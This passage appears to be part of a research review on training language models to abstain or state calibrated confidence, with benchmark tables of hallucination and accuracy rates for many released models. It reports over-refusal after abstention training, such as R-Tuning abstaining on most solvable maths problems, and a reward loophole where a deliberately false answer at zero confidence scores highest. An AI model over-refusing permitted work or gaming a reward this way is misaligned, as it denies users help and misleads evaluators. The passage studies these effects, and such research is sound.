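| Model | Refusals, mathematics | Refusals, factual questions | Accuracy, school maths (GSM8K) | Accuracy, AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (base) | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
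| Qwen2.5 7B (chat) | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (chat) | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

For the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, errors on unanswerable mathematics fell from 99% to 27%. The smallest model hardly changed on mathematics until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training data. But larger shares of unanswerable problems usually lowered accuracy on solvable ones. At a 50% share, Llama's average accuracy fell from about 36% to 25%.

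This reward teaches a model to recognize faulty questions, but not to admit ignorance in general. If a problem is clearly solvable but too hard for the model, "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so the model still scores better on average by guessing. In a manual check, only about 87% of the edited problems were unanswerable, so some of the training problems rewarded needless refusals.

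The remedy worked poorly for Fengji Zhang and colleagues' search model. Without the worked examples, making 30% of the questions unanswerable raised refusals to 52.2% and lowered accuracy from 47.2% to 30.5%. After the worked examples, the same mixture raised refusals to only 1.8%.

### Abstaining in new domains

Refusals on factual questions rose sharply after training on mathematics, but this is only partial evidence that good abstention carries over. All of those questions were unanswerable, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%. Shi and colleagues measured accuracy only on mathematics, so they can't rule out that the model also began refusing factual questions it could answer.

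Wei and colleagues provide a better test, because they took models trained on factual questions and gave them solvable school mathematics problems:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.3% | 83.7% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% |
| TruthRL | 84.6% | 12.7% | 2.7% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the questions used for R-Tuning also ruined the model's mathematical ability. The R-Tuning model seems to over-refuse severely, but it may have been abstaining on problems that it could no longer solve. TruthRL preserved the model's mathematical ability and slightly reduced errors, partly because the model answered more problems correctly.

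All these tests use questions with a checkable answer or an objective flaw. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) points out that most research on training models to abstain has this limit. It leaves open how well such training carries over to matters of judgement, such as whether evidence is strong enough to support a conclusion.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of abstaining, a model can give its best answer with a probability and leave the decision to the reader. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train this with a method called RLCR. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the confidence the model states, the reward is

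$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, long used to assess weather forecasts. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81, while a wrong answer at 10% confidence loses only 0.01. If the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, stating 100% earns 0.20, and stating 0% earns nothing.

An answer with probability *p* of being right earns at most *p*² on average, and it earns that much only when the model states *p* as its confidence. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability as its confidence. With the Brier score alone, a model could earn the highest possible reward by deliberately giving a false answer with 0% confidence.

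The choice of scoring rule also matters. If the confidence term were the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, an honest answer with 50% confidence would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately false answer with 0% confidence would score higher, at 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA questions with some of the supporting paragraphs removed, then tested it on HotpotQA and six other sets. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of right answers:

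| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

RLCR alone does little to reduce wrong answers, because the model still answers every question. On HotpotQA its error rate is 37.9%, compared with 37.0% for the right-or-wrong reward. However, it lets a reader or a program discard answers below a chosen confidence. This is unreliable on the other datasets, where stated confidence and accuracy differ by an average of 21 points. A user who wants answers above 75% confidence might receive many whose true chance of being correct is nearer 50%. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

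Kalai and colleagues argue that in many applications a model should withhold a doubtful answer rather than give it with a low-confidence warning, because some users ignore such warnings.

### Withholding parts of a long answer

Abstention is poorly suited to long answers because they usually mix correct and incorrect claims, and refusing to answer discards both. When *Only Say What You Know* applied an answer-or-abstain method to five sets of open-ended questions, Qwen3 8B's average VeriScore F1 fell from 65.6 to 30.2. A refusal scores zero on this metric.

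The paper's own method, calibration-aware generation, makes the decision for each step of the model's reasoning. To create the training data, VeriScore checks the claims in each step of the model's own reasoning. Steps with a high enough share of supported claims get the label "reliable", and the others get "unreliable". GPT-5 then rewrites the model's answer to remove or soften whatever came from unreliable steps. Fine-tuning on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answers teaches the model to label its reasoning and adjust its answer to match in one pass.

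Suppose someone asks a model for a biography of a minor painter. The model might write down a birth year, an art school and a style, and mark only the style as reliable. The final answer would then describe the style and leave out the year and the school.

In a check of 1,000 examples, rewriting raised the average factual precision of the training answers from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the rewritten answers added nothing new. For some smaller models, the researchers added a further stage in which a stronger model corrects the smaller one's predictions, word by word, on text that the smaller one has written. These are average F1 scores:

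| Model | Original | Answer or abstain | Calibration-aware | With the further stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 60.6 | 37.9 | 63.2 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.6 | 30.2 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 67.5 | 44.2 | 73.1 | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 24.2 | 71.8 | not reported |

The gains are larger than those from either reinforcement learning reward in the same comparison. But F1 doesn't show how many wrong claims a model drops and how many right ones it loses. VeriScore also both labelled the training steps and scored the test answers, so part of the gain may reflect VeriScore's mistakes.

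### Who should set the penalty

Every method in this section needs a judgement of how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state this, because the harm an error does depends on the situation. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does little harm, whereas inventing an elevator's capacity limit could be dangerous. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. If the prompt states the penalty, the same model can guess in a quiz but decline to answer in a clinic when it is unsure, and testers can check whether it adjusts correctly.

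In other work, the developer sets the number during training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses the reward from the threshold rule and suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, where 100 implies a threshold of 99%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the penalty at 1 and lets the developer choose the reward for "I don't know", which moves the threshold in the same way.

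A fixed penalty suits a product with one purpose, but not a general chatbot that answers both homework and medical questions. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely specify a confidence threshold, so the developer will have to choose a default even for a model that can follow a stated penalty. Companies that build on the model could override the default in their own standing instructions. A hospital, for example, could state the penalty for its chatbot so that patients don't have to. For now, this would require more training or an added check, since all four leading models scored below zero when the stated penalty was 3.

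## What error figures for released models show

Companies that sell chatbots have already chosen widely different defaults. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Each rate is a share of the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. GPT-5.5 had fewer such questions because its accuracy of 57% was the highest Artificial Analysis had measured at the time.

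### Splitting the error rate in two

The share of all questions that a model gets wrong is

$$\text{error rate}=(1-\text{accuracy})\times\text{hallucination rate}$$

GPT-5.5's error rate is 0.43 × 0.86, or 37%. The first factor is lower for models that answer more questions correctly, and the second is lower for models that guess less.

Artificial Analysis sometimes publishes a model's net score *N* and hallucination rate *h* without its accuracy *a*. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, so *N* = *a* − (1 − *a*)*h*, which gives

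$$a=\frac{N+h}{1+h}$$

Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had a hallucination rate of 50%. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a net score of 40, seven points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini's net score was 33. Its accuracy must therefore have been about 0.83/1.50, or 55%.

The table below does the same for seven models on the original set of 6,000 questions, which test what a model can recall without searching. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 come from VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. Those for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 come from Artificial Analysis (2026), and those for Claude Opus 5 are worked out from the accuracy and net score that Artificial Analysis lists:

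| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 58% | 33% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | 40% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | 22% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 62% | 24% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 64% | 22% | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 24% | 9% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-5.5 gave many more wrong answers. Claude Fable 5 answered ten more questions per hundred correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the two had the same error rate because Gemini 3.1 Pro withheld more of its doubtful answers.

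Differences of two or three points in this table may not mean anything. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated AA-Omniscience and reported that better grading had slightly raised scores. Fable 5's net score went from 40 in June to 43 in later lists, probably for this reason. The Gemini and GPT-5.5 figures are from before the update.

### Changes from one release to the next

Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the same hallucination rate as Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, but it was much more accurate. Its accuracy was 14 points higher than that of the previous leader, Grok 4, which Artificial Analysis (2025) had ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was therefore at most about 40%, and it must have been wrong on at least about 53% of the questions.

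Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro, but its hallucination rate was 38 points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

Because the error rate is a product, each change in it is also a product of two ratios:

| Releases | Questions not answered correctly | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
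| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3 Pro | × 0.77 or less | × 1.00 | × 0.77 or less |
| Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro | × 0.97 | × 0.57 | × 0.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | × 0.91 (estimate) | × 0.55 | × 0.50 |
| Claude Fable 5 to 5.1 | × 0.95 | × 1.14 | × 1.08 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to have withheld wrong answers more often than right ones. When Gemini 3 Pro gave an answer, it was right about 57% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro left about 17 more questions per hundred without a full answer. Withholding that many of Gemini 3 Pro's answers at random would have removed about ten right ones, but accuracy didn't fall. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have lost some right answers and gained others, since the totals show only the net change. Even so, this is a better tradeoff than that of the simple safeguard Kalai and colleagues tried on Gemini 3 Pro, which removed 19 wrong answers per hundred SimpleQA questions but also ten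 right ones.

The OpenAI row assumes a starting accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% and that accuracy rose by 4 points, but doesn't give either accuracy figure. If GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was 57%, the same as GPT-5.5's, the error rate fell from about 40% to 20%. For any starting accuracy between 50% and 65%, the number of wrong answers roughly halved, and most of the reduction came from guessing less.

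GPT-5.5, the previous generation, had a net score 14 points higher than GPT-5.4's. Artificial Analysis attributes the gain largely to greater knowledge, with only a modest improvement in the hallucination rate.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 1.8 more questions per hundred correctly than Fable 5, but it also gave 1.8 more wrong answers, so its net score stayed the same. Its hallucination rate rose by 9 points, which overstates the change. The rate would have risen by 3.5 points even with the same number of wrong answers, because it is calculated only over the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and Fable 5.1 had fewer of those. Artificial Analysis also reports that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, which means it declined 6.6%. Right and wrong answers make up 91.0%, so about 2.4% were partly right.

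### High accuracy without many guesses

The question set changed in October 2026 with version 1.1, and Artificial Analysis warns against comparing the new scores with the old ones. (Scores on the published questions closely match those on the private ones, so outsiders can run a fair version of the test themselves.)

On 1 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis's list, at 68%. Its net score was 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly, and its hallucination rate was about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. By the formula above, it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly.

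When the benchmark first appeared a year earlier, Anthropic's models led it because of their low hallucination rates, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most accurate. Anthropic now has the most accurate models, and Google has the two with the lowest hallucination rates.

Which model is better depends on the cost of an error. The last three columns score each model with a different penalty for a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis did not state these penalties to the models, which might have adjusted if it had:

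| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 45 | 18 |

With no penalty for errors, Fable 5.1 leads by nine points. Carbon overtakes it once the penalty for each wrong answer is a little more than half a point. At a penalty of 9, only Carbon scores higher than a model that abstains on every question.

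The lowest hallucination rate on the list, 4%, belongs to another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon. This doesn't make Argon the most reliable source of answers, because it must have abstained, or been only partly right, on about half of the questions or more. It is not among the three models with the highest net scores, so its net score was at most 46 and its accuracy at most about 48%. On an earlier list, the lowest rate was 1% and belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small open model. It can't hold many facts, so it presumably got that rate by declining nearly everything it didn't know.

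The most knowledgeable models do not necessarily guess often. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had high accuracy and guessed frequently, while Carbon had fairly high accuracy and guessed very little. Some weak models also guess little, because they attempt few questions.

Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index can fall when a model learns more and makes no new errors. The index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, with a lower rate counting in a model's favor. Suppose Fable 5.1 learned one more fact and correctly answered a question it used to abstain on. Its accuracy would rise from 68% to 69%, adding 0.10 points to the index. But its 22 wrong answers would now be a share of 31 questions instead of 32, so its hallucination rate would rise from 68.8% to 71.0%, subtracting 0.11 points. Using the error rate instead of the hallucination rate would avoid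 this.

### Long answers with citations

Short questions with one answer are easy to check, but most people don't use chatbots that way. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) tested models in longer conversations on law, research, medical guidelines and programming, and found much higher hallucination rates. Claude Opus 4.5, which was wrong on about a third of the AA-Omniscience questions, had a hallucination rate of about 60% without web search and about 30% with it. GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search was also close to 30%. No configuration in the study did better than Opus 4.5 with search.

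The benchmark has 950 opening questions, 200 on programming and 250 on each of the other subjects. One is whether a witness may testify about something a defendant said the night before an alleged assault. After the model replies, a second language model plays the user and writes a follow-up question. Each question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

Outside programming, a checking program extracts each claim that comes with a source. It searches the web, opens the full text of the source where it can, including PDFs, and asks two questions. Does the source exist as described, and does it support the claim? A claim counts as a hallucination if the answer to either question is no. The rate is

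$$H=\frac{\text{hallucinated claims}}{\text{claims extracted and checkable}}$$

In one example, a model cited the correct paper for SimpleQA but wrongly described the benchmark's questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge. The questions must have answers that don't change over time. A checker that only confirmed that the paper exists would have missed the error.

Replies about programming contain fewer citations, so the program checks the whole reply for packages that don't exist, imports that would fail, and functions or arguments that the model made up.

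Other tests give far lower figures, even for models of about the same generation:

| Test | Model | Web search | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | Claude Opus 4.5 | No | Questions answered wrongly | 33% |
| HalluHard | Claude Opus 4.5 | No | Claims or code replies that fail the check | about 60% |
| HalluHard | Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | Claims or code replies that fail the check | about 30% |
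| SimpleQA | GPT-5-thinking | Yes | Questions not answered correctly | 4.9% |
| LongFact | GPT-5 models | No | Claims that fail the check | about 1% |

The LongFact figure comes from OpenAI, and Fan, Delsad and colleagues cite it as a reason for building a harder test. LongFact tests long answers about subjects that are well documented on the web. Models with search also score close to the ceiling on SimpleQA, which is below 100% because about 3% of the items are faulty.

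Several features of HalluHard raise its hallucination rates, and the most important is probably the demand for citations. A model without search has to recall the source as well as the fact, and models often fabricate references. Suppose a model names a real and relevant source for 70% of its claims, and 60% of those sources support the claim. Only 42% of the claims would pass, so the hallucination rate would be 58% even if most of the failed claims were true. HalluHard's 60% rate for Opus 4.5 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of what the model wrote was false.

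The subjects are also obscure. Half of the research questions come from papers with between 5 and 30 citations. All the papers date from 2023 or earlier, so the models have probably trained on them, but few other texts will have repeated the same information. Some prompts encourage models to make things up. One is a request for five libraries in the programming language Scala that use a particular method of keeping computers in sync, and a model that can correctly name only three may make up the other two.

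Hallucination rates rose in later turns of a conversation, which the researchers attribute to models building on their own earlier mistakes. Letting a model reason before answering reduced hallucination, but longer reasoning didn't always reduce it further.

The checker makes mistakes too, though these can't explain most of the gap. Fan, Delsad and colleagues had two people annotate about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The checker agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of the verdicts about whether a source existed and 87.9% of those about whether it supported the claim. The two people agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively. If the checker reversed 12% of all verdicts, equally in both directions, a measured rate of 30% would correspond to a true rate of about 24%, and 60% to about 63%. The real errors may be less balanced, for instance because a source that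 exists counts against the model if the checker can't find it.

Like factual precision, this rate ignores completeness, so a model could lower it by citing only the sources it is sure of.

Search roughly halved Opus 4.5's hallucination rate, but many of its claims still went beyond what the cited pages supported. Teaching a model more facts or making it decline more questions would not necessarily fix this failure to follow a source. The entailment rewards that Roit and colleagues used for summaries address it more directly.

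### Why the causes are hard to separate

A company may change a model's size, training data, objectives and reasoning between releases, and error figures show only the combined result. Artificial Analysis thinks size explains much of the difference in accuracy. Among open models, whose sizes are public, it finds a strong relationship between size and accuracy on AA-Omniscience. It also suggested that Grok 4 ranked first for accuracy in November 2025 because of its size, which Elon Musk had put at 3 trillion parameters. This fits the earlier evidence on capacity, but companies often train larger models on more text as well, so we can't tell from this relationship how much the data contributes.

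Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate fell while its accuracy stayed the same. This looks like the effect of training a model to abstain, and TruthRL produced a similar pattern in a small model. But a check at answer time could also produce this pattern, without any new training.

Some published scores combine answers from more than one model. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's system passed some requests that it flagged for safety to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of tasks across the Intelligence Index, mostly on scientific questions, including some in AA-Omniscience. Fable 5.1 had a similar arrangement. Some of the biology answers counted in Fable's scores may therefore have come from a model that knows less about biology.

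Comparing one model at different settings avoids most of these problems because the training is the same. Claude Opus 5 had an accuracy of 60% and a net score of 35 at its second-highest reasoning setting, and 61% and 37 at its highest. Its error rate therefore fell from about 25% to 24%. The extra reasoning at the highest setting made little difference, but these figures don't show how much the model gains from reasoning overall.

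To isolate the effect of a change in training, a developer has to train the same model with and without it. The Kimi team did this for rewritten text but reported only accuracy. TruthRL did it for the abstention reward, but with a model far smaller than the ones people now use.
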